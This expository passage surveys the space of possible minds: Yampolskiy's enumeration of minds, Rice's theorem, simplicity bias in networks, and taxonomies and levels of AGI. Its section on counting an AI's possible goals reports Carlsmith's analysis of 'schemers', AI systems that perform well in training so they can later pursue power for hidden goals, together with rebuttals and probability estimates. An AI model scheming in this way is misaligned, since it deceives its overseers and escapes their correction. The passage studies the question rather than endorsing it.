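Given that decision, Yampolskiy proposes a way to generate every mind. The procedure takes a whole number, such as 42, and checks whether it encodes a mind. If it does, the procedure adds it to the list; if not, it discards the number. It then moves to the next number. Starting at 42 would miss any minds with smaller numbers, but one can start at 0. He claims that every mind will appear after a predetermined number of steps.

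Yampolskiy himself notes that the check is the difficult part, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns *partial computable functions*, which are the functions that programs compute when they are allowed to run for ever on some inputs without answering. Let S be a set of program numbers with these two properties:

1. S contains at least one program but not all of them.
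2. If S contains a program, it also contains every other program that computes the same partial function.

By Rice's theorem, no program can decide membership of S, which would mean stopping with the right yes-or-no answer for every number.

The proof turns any such test into a solution of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a test could recognise minds by what they compute, and that a program which never answers is not a mind. Given a program P and a known mind M, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then does what M does. If P stops, the new program computes the same function as M, so it is a mind. If P runs for ever, the new program never answers, so it is not a mind. Applying the test to the new program would therefore show whether P stops, and Turing's work showed that no program can do this for every P.

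Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. It does not cover a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 symbols, or its speed, such as whether it gives its first answer within 100 steps, because programs that differ in these ways can compute the same function. If "shows intelligence" depends only on a program's answers, the theorem rules out a perfect test for it. If a mind must also have the right internal structure, as Block and Chalmers think, the theorem does not determine whether a perfect test is possible. Some structural properties are easy to test, such as the number of parts in a program. Others, such as whether a program will ever enter a particular state, have no general test, for reasons separate from Rice's theorem.

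### Lists without a perfect test

A set can be listed if some test eventually confirms every member and never confirms anything else, even if the test runs for ever on some non-members. Lecture slides from Florida State University give the standard example, the set of programs that stop when they receive their own number as input. A program can list this set by running every program on its own number and writing down the number of each one that stops, even though no program can decide which programs belong to the set.

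The lister has to run the programs in turns to avoid getting stuck on one that never stops. Schmidhuber describes a schedule in which the first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so each program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. His paper uses this method to run every computable universe, including some that contain life, without whoever runs them having to recognise it. In the same way, it is easy to run every program that is a mind along with all those that are not, but it is hard to produce a list of only the minds.

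By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, an extension of Rice's result, a program can list exactly the programs that satisfy a purely behavioural definition only if each listed program qualifies because of finitely many of its answers. Any other program that gives those answers must then qualify too, even if it never answers anything else, so the list would have to include finite lookup tables. For example, if a mind were defined as any program that passes a fixed set of ten conversations, a table with the right replies to those conversations would also be a mind.

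If a mind must respond to every input, such tables don't count as minds. But then no program can list all the minds, for the same reason that no program can list all the machines that print digits forever. Suppose a program lists all the computable thermostats that always respond, starting with P₁, P₂ and P₃. The table shows what each does after one, two and three cold readings.

| Program | After 1 reading | After 2 readings | After 3 readings |
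|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **On** | On | On |
| P₂ | Off | **Off** | Off |
| P₃ | On | Off | **On** |
| New thermostat | Off | On | Off |

If a program lists thermostat programs that always respond by turning the heat on or off, we can use the list to build a new thermostat. After n readings, it runs the nth program on those readings and does the opposite. It always responds, because every program on the list does, but it isn't on the list, because it differs from the nth program after n readings. The same argument applies to policies in Legg and Hutter's sense, which must have an action for every history, so no program can list all the computable policies, even though there are only countably many.

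Some smaller classes are easier to list. A program can list every program in which the number of times each loop runs is fixed before that loop starts. These programs always give an answer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they cannot compute some functions that other programs compute for every input, and a diagonal argument like the one above produces such a function.

If computable minds may sometimes fail to answer, a program can list them all, with exactly one program for each. Richard Friedberg proved this in 1958 for the partial computable functions, even though no program can always tell whether two others compute the same function. Roughly, he lets each place on the list copy a program for as long as that program seems different from the earlier ones. If it later seems to be a duplicate, he finishes that place as a spare function that appears nowhere else.

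If programs with the same behaviour count as one mind, there is still a list without duplicates. No general method can find a given program's match on the list, because such a method could also tell whether any two programs behave the same, which is impossible in general. The list also includes every computable function, whether or not a mind would compute it.

### Yampolskiy's time limit

Yampolskiy responds to Rice's theorem by putting an arbitrary time limit on the test, so that it always finishes but may give wrong answers. For example, if the test allows each program a million steps in a sample conversation, a program that needs a million and one steps for its first reply fails, even if the reply would have been good. His proof from delays gives infinitely many such programs, because a long enough pause makes any mind too slow to pass.

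Even a limit that grows with the program's length, by any computable formula, must sometimes be too short. If it were always long enough, one could run a confirming test up to the limit and treat a lack of confirmation as a "no". That would be the perfect test that Rice's theorem rules out. The same reasoning undermines the claim that every mind appears after a predetermined number of steps.

Repeatedly raising the limit works better. One can test the first program for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three, and so on. If a confirming test exists, this procedure eventually lists every mind, but it never permanently rejects a program. The list is also out of numerical order. If it were in order, one could find out whether 500 encodes a mind by waiting until the list had passed 500.

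Another solution is to limit how long each mind can take to act. If every program must choose an action within a million steps, and takes a default action otherwise, they all respond every time, and a program can list them. This gives a definite set of agents, but it excludes minds that need more steps, and which minds those are depends on the reference machine.

In practice, no search could get far through any of these lists. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) applies Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations, the most the universe could have performed since it began, to searches that try programs one after another. A search that used all 10¹²⁰ operations would be guaranteed to find only programs of up to about 400 bits, or 50 characters of ordinary text.

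### The smallest mind

Yampolskiy treats minds as whole numbers and calls the one with the lowest number the smallest mind. Such a mind must exist, because any non-empty set of whole numbers has a lowest member. But which mind has the lowest number depends on the notation, and one can design a reference machine that gives that number to any chosen mind.

He suggests that if universal Turing machines count as minds, the smallest known ones are candidates. Researchers have found universal machines with 9 states and 3 symbols, 4 states and 6 symbols, 5 states and 5 symbols, and 2 states and 18 symbols. Which of these four is smallest depends on how size is measured. The 2-state machine has the fewest states, and the 3-symbol machine has the fewest symbols. The machine with 4 states and 6 symbols needs only 22 rules, and he describes it as the least complex standard machine known.

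It is also doubtful whether a universal machine is a mind. Yampolskiy uses one as the body that runs other minds, and without a program it has no goals or knowledge of its own. If it does count as a mind, many simpler machines might count too, such as a thermostat, which needs only two rules.

He distinguishes the size of a mind's number from the mind's complexity, which he proposes to measure by Kolmogorov complexity. A mind with a huge number can still be simple if the number has a short description. This measure is less sensitive to notation, but changing the reference machine can still reverse the order of two minds whose complexities are close.

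### Minds beyond understanding and minds that never die

Yampolskiy also concludes that some minds are too large for any human to understand fully. A human mind has finitely many states, and other minds have more. If a person used one of their own states to represent each state of a larger mind, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two of its states would get the same representation, and the person couldn't tell them apart. But people rarely understand things in that way. Someone who knows the rule for adding 1 understands a counter of any length, including one with far more states than a brain. Some large minds may have no such simple rule, but having more states than a human mind doesn't prove that they lack one.

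Yampolskiy's other conclusion is that minds are "theoretically immortal". The procedure for generating minds could always produce a dead person's mind again, so he thinks the idea of that mind can never be destroyed and existed before the universe did. He compares the mind's return to reincarnation.

The number lasts forever, but Yampolskiy himself insists that a string is not a mind. A program that prints all strings would eventually print every lost play by Sophocles. The plays are still lost, because the program would also print every possible misquotation, and nobody could tell which version was right. Picking out one string of a billion bits from all the others of that length takes a billion bits of information, and the program supplies none of it.

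Schmidhuber similarly argues that a very short program can compute all universes, but computing a particular one usually takes a long program. He also believes technology could bring people back from the dead, but his method begins by recording how the person's brain is connected.

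## Claims about all minds or most minds

Some writers have used the sheer number of possible minds to draw conclusions about what all of them, or most of them, are like. In his 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses it to argue against sweeping claims:

1. Consider only minds whose make-up takes at most a trillion bits to specify.
2. There are about two to the trillionth power of these, a number with 301 billion digits.
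3. A claim that all minds do something is false if even one of them doesn't, so it has two to the trillionth power chances to fail.
4. A claim that at least one mind does something is true if any of them does, so it has just as many chances to succeed.
5. We should therefore resist saying that all minds do something, or that no mind does.

Step 2 counts strings rather than minds, and many strings specify no mind or repeat one already counted. This hardly matters, because even if only one string in 10^1,000,000,000 specified a new mind, the number of minds would still have 300 billion digits.

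Yudkowsky describes two mistakes people make when they reason about other minds from their own case. One is to predict what another mind will do by imagining what they would do in its place. The other is to think of reasons against doing something and conclude that no mind would do it, as if a ghost in the machine could read the mind's source code and reject it. Agreement among humans is weak evidence about other minds, because all eight billion people share one brain design.

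However, the word "chances" suggests that each mind has an independent chance of being an exception. If that chance were one in a billion, a claim about all of ten billion minds would have a probability of about 0.00005 of being true, and a claim about all of two to the trillionth power minds would almost certainly be false. Programs are not independent in this way, because one proof can cover them all. It is proven that no program solves the halting problem, so that universal claim is true, and the existential claim that some trillion-bit program solves it is false, however many programs there are. Yudkowsky's essay is compatible with such theorems, since it claims only that a mind exists for almost any "logically consistent property".

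A counterexample usually refutes a claim about all minds more convincingly than an appeal to the large number of possible minds. Suppose someone claims that all minds try to keep existing. One can take any mind's program and add a line that makes it switch itself off after an hour. That one program would refute the claim even if there were only ten possible minds.

A large share of the space doesn't make a kind of mind likely to exist, either. A commenter on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of the essay made this point about programs that torture simulated people. Such a program would exist because someone chose it or made a small mistake while trying to create something kinder, so its share of the space has almost no bearing on how likely it is to exist.

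### Are most possible minds smarter than humans?

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) claim that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. They treat the space of minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms, and they base this claim on the limited number of these algorithms that human minds can perform.

The argument shows at most that most minds are not human, and a non-human mind may be less intelligent than a human one. Yampolskiy turns one mind into infinitely many by varying its favourite number, which works for a very unintelligent mind as well as a brilliant one. Both resulting sets are countably infinite, so neither is larger.

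Counting policies over a fixed number of steps gives a finite total and a definite answer, but it doesn't help the claim. A thermostat that receives ten readings has about 10⁶¹⁶ possible policies, each with 2,046 entries. An entry is sensible if it turns the heat on when the latest reading was cold and off when it was warm. If every policy counts equally, each entry has an even chance of being sensible, and fewer than one policy in 10¹⁹ is sensible in at least 60% of its entries. Nearly all the policies are much worse at heating a room than an ordinary thermostat. Someone could refuse to call these erratic policies minds, but the answer would then depend on how many they excluded.

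### Proportions in an infinite list

The set of all programs cannot be weighted equally, because it is countably infinite and the probabilities of its members have to add up to 1. If every program had the same probability p, the sum would be zero if p were zero and infinite if p were greater than zero.

The usual substitute is density. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) defines it using the probability that a whole number picked at random from 1 to N belongs to a given set. If this probability approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the set's density. The even numbers, for example, have a density of ½.

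Density depends on the order of the list. Suppose even numbers stand for minds smarter than humans and odd numbers for all others.

| Order of the list | Share of smarter minds |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, … | 1/2 |
| 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, … | 1/3 |
| 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3, 10, 12, 5, … | 2/3 |

Every number appears exactly once in each list, so both lists contain the same minds. Putting 99 even numbers before each odd one would give a list in which 99% of minds are smarter than humans.

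Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove the more general result that one can recode any set of numbers as a set with any chosen density, so that a program with access to either set could work out the other. For instance, multiplying the second member by 2, the third by 3 and so on spreads the members further and further apart, which brings the density down to zero.

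### What almost all Turing machines do

Programs have one natural order, by size. Hamkins and Miasnikov study how the proportion of n-state Turing machines that behave in a certain way changes as n grows. Their machines write 0s and 1s on a tape that has a left end but no right end. Each machine has a halt state in addition to its n ordinary states. It needs 2n rules, and there are 4(n + 1) possibilities for each rule, so there are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs. That makes 64 programs with one state and 20,736 with two.

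Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov prove that a quick test can settle whether a program halts for almost all programs, a share that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. The test works because almost all programs run off the left end of the tape. In a machine with very many states, each early step almost always leads to a new state. Half of the possible rules for that state move the head left and half move it right, so the head moves as if by coin toss. It starts on the leftmost square, so half the programs run off at the first step. Another eighth run off at the third step, after moving right, left and left. When the number of states is very large, about 92% run off within 100 steps. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind eventually reaches the edge with probability 1.

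The halting problem remains unsolved because the hard cases all lie in the remainder, which has density zero. The result also depends on details of the machine. Almost all programs halt if running off the tape counts as halting, and almost none do if it doesn't. The proof fails on a tape that is endless in both directions, because the head can't run off it. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether the result still holds there. For every type of Turing machine, they prove only the much weaker result that about 13.5% of programs have no rule that leads to the halt state and so never halt.

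They give a similar warning about programming languages such as C++. Far more texts contain syntax errors than don't, so if a text with errors counts as a program that does nothing, almost every program does nothing. A machine that runs off its tape after a few steps, or a program that won't start, isn't a mind on any account that requires intelligence. Facts about most programs may therefore be no evidence about most minds.

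### Unequal weights

Unequal weights make "most" meaningful for an infinite set of minds. Under a universal prior the weights have a finite total, so "most minds" can mean minds that together have more than half of the total weight. When infinitely many weights have a finite total, some finite group has 99% of it. A claim about most minds then becomes a claim about finitely many minds, mainly ones with short programs. Infinitely many highly intelligent minds could together have less weight than a single mind as simple as a thermostat. Which programs are short depends on the reference machine.

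Neural networks provide another measure. A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and choosing the parameters at random gives each function a probability. Take a single unit with two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if ax + by + c is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If a, b and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0 and four always output 1, so the output is constant for 59% of the settings, although only 2 of the 16 possible functions are constant. Eleven other functions come from one setting each. No setting produces the remaining three, which include "exactly one input is 1".

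In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) found a much larger effect in a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and if all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the network's parameters and counted how often each function appeared. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a list of their outputs compresses well. A curve with no adjustable constants fitted the counts closely. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and implies that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion samples are too few to measure how rare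 the rarest functions are.

The bias depends on the network's design. Different ways of drawing the parameters made little difference in that experiment, but Mingard and colleagues prove in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) that the bias disappears in the limit of fully chaotic networks, which amplify tiny differences between inputs. All functions are then equally likely. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that the bias depends especially on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that moving networks towards chaos weakens the bias and makes them worse at handling new data. The bias can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work on transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. Researchers constructed noisy data sets that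 the transformers failed to learn because of their bias towards simpler functions.

### Counting an AI's possible goals

The choice of measure is central to a dispute about what goals an AI will acquire in training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the risk of "schemers", AI systems that perform well in training as a way to gain power for their own long-term goals. One argument for expecting schemers counts goals. Suppose that training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins:

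1. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. It must want gold coins, something very closely linked to them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because each of these goals gives it a reason to perform well for now.
3. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn a high reward.
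4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step, because it seems to depend on training being equally likely to produce any of these systems. Even if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a person who prefers Mexican food may still choose it. Training may easily overcome even an enormous ratio. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a figure Carlsmith made up. If each step of training can halve the range of goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith also notes that the space of goals seems to require a measure rather than a count.

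He gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" version of the argument. There are many ways to be a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training will avoid them all. If ordinary training methods produce goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, and he says this number comes from his gut.

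Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong, but networks trained in this way still learn to add. Researchers have rewarded failure to make networks that fit the examples and fail on everything else, but ordinary training avoids such networks. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no known reason to favour any outcome. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

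Some commenters replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions come from many more settings than complicated ones, as with the single unit above, so counting settings predicts that networks will learn. On this view, counting and simplicity are parts of one argument. Another commenter asked what counting adds once functions are weighted by simplicity. This commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent trained on a video game with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes.

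The addition example is strong evidence against weighting all functions equally, but weaker evidence against schemers, because a schemer would also perform well on new tests if it expected to benefit from doing so. Ruling out schemers would require showing that training favours some property they lack. Belrose and Pope suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. They only sketch this argument, and a sketch isn't enough to support an estimate as low as 0.1%.

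*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle. A "random" chord therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it, and the same is true of a random goal.

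One commenter objected that friendly goals are rare under almost every measure, unless someone builds them in. The post's author replied that most DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would probably give it no legs, but evolution has made legs common among intelligent animals. Training is also a selection process, and nobody yet knows how hard it is to make it select for friendliness.

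### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which often comes up in these debates, is a claim about which minds are possible, not about what most minds are like. In the wording that Ziesche and Yampolskiy quote, "more or less any" final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake) could in principle go together with almost any level of intelligence. If the thesis is true, then in a grid with a row for each level of intelligence and a column for each final goal, nearly every cell contains at least one possible mind. The thesis could still be true if one cell contained a single mind and the next a billion, or if engineers never built a mind from either.

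The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a thermostat, which is too simple to have the goal of proving theorems. For capable minds, the best support for the thesis is a program that Orseau and colleagues consider. It can take any goal and work out the best actions for it, so replacing the goal leaves its abilities unchanged. This works only for goals that a program can evaluate, and it may take an impractical amount of computing. Within those limits, it shows that a brilliant mind could have either a terrible goal or a kind one, which refutes the claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind must have good goals.

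According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents share a limited number of instrumental values, such as self-preservation, that are useful for achieving other goals. "Many" is a claim about frequency, so anyone who defends the thesis has to say which goals they are counting and how they weight them.

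## Taxonomies by origin, substrate and capability

Claims about all or most minds have to hold across an enormous and varied set. Many writers have instead sorted minds into kinds and asked what the members of each kind have in common. A good classification puts every mind in exactly one class, and knowing a mind's class should let us predict something else about it. The periodic table does this for chemical elements by sorting atoms by their number of protons, and an element's place in the table helps to predict how it reacts.

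It is easy to build a taxonomy that puts every mind in exactly one class, but much harder to build one that supports inferences about the minds in each class. If every mind is a program and every program has a number, for example, one can divide minds into even and odd. But knowing a mind's class doesn't help predict how it thinks, and a change of notation can move it to the other class. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that researchers defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, should also fix their criteria in advance, so that nobody can later narrow the test to what one system does well.

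### Origin

Yampolskiy sorts minds by origin. Some are copies of existing minds, such as uploads, which simulate a particular person's brain in software. Others evolve, naturally or artificially, and others are designed to have certain properties. He also includes the Boltzmann brain, a complete mind formed by the random movement of particles. This is extremely rare but likely to happen somewhere in a vast enough universe.

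A mind's origin helps us guess some of its traits. Evolved minds usually try to survive, because ancestors that didn't try left fewer descendants. An upload probably shares the memories and character of the mind it was copied from. A Boltzmann brain's memories would almost certainly describe events that never happened.

The classes overlap. Engineers design a neural network's layout and training method, and training then repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve performance, which is a form of selection. A network that learns from human writing also copies something from human minds. An upload is a copy of a mind that evolved. One remedy is to record every process that contributed, which allows 15 combinations of the four but does not show how much each process contributed.

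Another problem is that the same program could come from a designer, evolution, copying or chance, so origin is not a property of the program. Block relied on this when he said his lookup table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident. Origin therefore classifies the histories of actual minds, not the possible minds in Yampolskiy's own set. He leaves open whether anyone could deduce a mind's origin from its design or actions. At best one could estimate the most likely origin, as archaeologists do when they decide whether a person shaped a piece of flint.

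Yampolskiy also sorts minds by whether they start with no knowledge, broad knowledge or specialised knowledge. The classification depends on when a mind is considered to start, since a language model has no knowledge when its training begins but a great deal by its first conversation.

### Substrate and body

In *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel classified minds mainly by their relation to a body. The table follows Yampolskiy's summary of Goertzel's classes and adds examples.

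| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singly embodied | Controls one physical or simulated system | A program that drives one car |
| Multiply embodied | Controls several disconnected systems | A program that flies ten drones |
| Flexibly embodied | Controls a changing number of systems | A program that directs whichever delivery robots are working |
| Non-embodied | Has a physical basis but doesn't use a body in the traditional way | A chess program |
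| Body-centred | Consists of patterns that arise between a body and its surroundings | A robot whose walk depends on the spring in its legs and the slope of the floor |
| Mindplex | Consists of collaborating units, each of which is a mind | A committee |
| Quantum | Has a body that relies on quantum physics | A program on a quantum computer |
| Classical | Has a body that relies on classical physics | A program on a laptop |

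The chess program on a laptop counts as both non-embodied and classical because the list mixes answers to different questions. Most of the overlap disappears if we ask separately how many bodies a mind controls (none, one, a fixed number or a changing number), whether its parts are minds, whether it relies on quantum effects, and whether it consists partly of interactions with its surroundings. The answers give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 classes, and each mind belongs to only one.

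Each answer supports different inferences about a mind. The program with ten drones can carry on after losing one, but the program with one car can't. A mindplex may disagree with itself, and it complicates any count of minds, since a committee of five could be one mind, five or six. Quantum effects may make a mind faster, but they don't enlarge the set of functions it can compute, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, although this may take exponentially longer.

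### Capability

J. Storrs Hall's *Beyond AI* (2007) compares the stages of a developing AI with human ability. Yampolskiy lists Hall's six classes:

- **Hypohuman:** below human ability
- **Diahuman:** a match for people in some areas, without general intelligence
- **Parahuman:** close to human but not quite the same, such as a person with technological enhancements
- **Allohuman:** equal to people overall, with different strengths
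- **Epihuman:** a little more capable than people
- **Hyperhuman:** far more capable than people

Hall's classes mix how capable a mind is with how much it resembles a person. Someone with a memory implant could be both parahuman and epihuman, while an ordinary person fits none of the classes, since they were meant for AIs. The scale also compares each mind only with humans, so two allohuman minds might have nothing in common.

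Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, which gives a scale of capability that isn't based on human performance. The class P contains the problems, such as sorting a list of names, that some program can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. NP-complete problems have answers that are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find them in every case. One example is deciding whether any group of numbers from a list of 100 large numbers adds up to a given total. Checking one group takes at most 99 additions, but there are about 10³⁰ groups. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

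Yampolskiy suggests classifying minds by the hardest class of problems they can solve efficiently. The choice of reference machine hardly matters, because ordinary machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so P contains the same problems on all of them. But these classes describe what happens as problems grow without limit. A mind with finite memory can handle only problems up to a certain length, and a large enough table could store all the answers. Strictly speaking, then, a person and a pocket calculator belong to the same class. Yampolskiy also mentions a class of "AI-complete" minds, those with general intelligence, but his example of that class is humans, so it again measures minds against humans.

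In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence by the source of their advantage. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

The distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence helps to predict which problems each form could solve easily. An upload running 10,000 times faster than a brain would have 27 years of thinking time every day, but still have to wait for a seed to grow. A collective does best when a problem splits into parts its members can work on separately. Bostrom thinks that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter most in the short term. The forms can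 also overlap, as in a team of a million fast uploads. Under Legg and Hutter's theory, a speed superintelligence would not score any higher for being fast.

### Lists, questions and axes

Some schemes list examples of minds without trying to define separate classes. Kevin Kelly's "A Taxonomy of Minds" (2007) has 29 entries, including a superfast human mind, a hive mind and a "guardian angel" that exists only to enhance its owner's mind. Yampolskiy calls it "really just a list". Three entries cover minds with general intelligence, self-awareness or both, but none covers minds with neither. The list is more useful for suggesting cases that other schemes missed than for classifying minds.

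Patrick Roberts's *Mind Making* (2009) asks ten questions about a mind, such as whether it learns, whether it can doubt its beliefs and whether it can recognise other minds. If each had a clear yes-or-no answer, they would define 1,024 non-overlapping classes. But Roberts also asks how well a mind does some of these things, and his question about feeling has no agreed test. Sloman, who rejected any single boundary between minds and other things, similarly drew up fifteen contrasts, such as whether a system can delay its goals.

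Ivan Havel replaces classes with positions in a space. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Havel gives every conceivable ability its own axis. Some axes have a measured scale, others only an order from weaker to stronger, and others only "yes" and "no". Each intelligence is a point in this space, and its position along an axis shows how much of that ability it has. The space can include minds that fit no class, such as one that is half human and half machine.

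Deciding which minds are close together is difficult because the result depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a person scores 5 for memory and 5 for reasoning, mind X scores 8 and 5, and mind Y scores 5 and 7. Y is closer to the person, at a distance of 2, while X is at a distance of 3. If three very similar tests replace the reasoning score, and Y scores 7 on each while the person and X score 5, Y's distance grows to √(2² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.5. X is now closer, although neither mind has changed. An axis that only ranks minds doesn't give distances between them.

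Even without distances, the points form a partial order, like the policies in the Two Coins Game, but many pairs remain unranked. If a mind can be worse than, equal to or better than a person at each of ten abilities, there are 59,049 combinations. In 57,002 of them, the mind is better at something and worse at something else, so neither the mind nor the person ranks above the other. A single line from hypohuman to hyperhuman leaves out these mixed cases, though the figures count possible combinations, not minds.

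*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) turns such a space back into levels. It scores an agent on each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or tool use, by the agent's worst result in that family. To reach a level, the agent must pass a threshold in every family, so excellent reasoning can't make up for poor memory. The level still depends on how the researchers group abilities into families and set the thresholds.

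### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose the best-known levels for AI systems. They grade a system's performance against that of skilled adults, and separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
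| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Morris and colleagues grade a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so Block's lookup table could reach a high level. Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as calculators. In September 2023, they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level of general AI and left the four general levels above it empty.

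A general system must reach the required performance on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks or how many. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 70 tasks out of 100 and the 20th percentile on the rest. It is an Exceptional AGI if 60 tasks are enough, but only an Emerging AGI if 90 are required. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%.

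The level also depends on which humans the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. If the best human chess player died, a program that could beat everyone else would move from Exceptional to Superhuman without getting any better. The Superhuman level also includes both systems slightly better than the best human and systems that are far better.

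Morris and colleagues designed these levels partly to help people anticipate risks. They expect misuse and errors at the lower levels, widespread job losses around Expert AGI, and the most extreme dangers at the two highest levels. They grade autonomy separately, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people can choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. This makes their risk predictions more plausible, since the same system is more dangerous when it acts without supervision.

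*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) bases its levels on autonomy and self-improvement rather than human percentiles. To reach its level for self-improving AI, for example, a system must keep improving in at least one domain for seven days in a row. The seven-day threshold had to be chosen, but whether a system meets it doesn't depend on how well people perform.

### Profiles of agents

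Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade each system from 0 to 5 on four properties: how far it acts without outside direction (autonomy), how much it can affect its environment (efficacy), how many subgoals it can balance (goal complexity), and how many kinds of task it can handle (generality).

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
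|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles form a partial order. Claude ranks above AlphaGo because it does at least as well on every dimension. Neither Claude nor the car ranks above the other, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality.

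Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that each grade has consequences for regulation. Systems with more autonomy need closer monitoring, and those with more efficacy, especially in the physical world, need stricter safety checks. Complex goals make it harder to verify that a system is doing what people want. A system's generality helps regulators decide whether rules for one industry are enough.

The efficacy grades weight the size of an agent's effects by the importance of its environment, so complete control over a simulation and slight influence on the physical world both get a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grades as rough guides whose weights may need adjusting. Connecting a chatbot to a robot raises the chatbot's efficacy without changing its program, so a profile describes a mind in a particular setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest matching goal complexity to the classes of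 complexity theory, but they pair the top grade with undecidable problems. Taken literally, this would mean that no program could reach the top grade.

A scheme need not have four dimensions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects attributes of AI agents from 21 works. One of these is "temporal coherence", which concerns memory, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat memory as one source of goal complexity.

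### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI in ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI. The table shows the paper's scores for two of OpenAI's language models.

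| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
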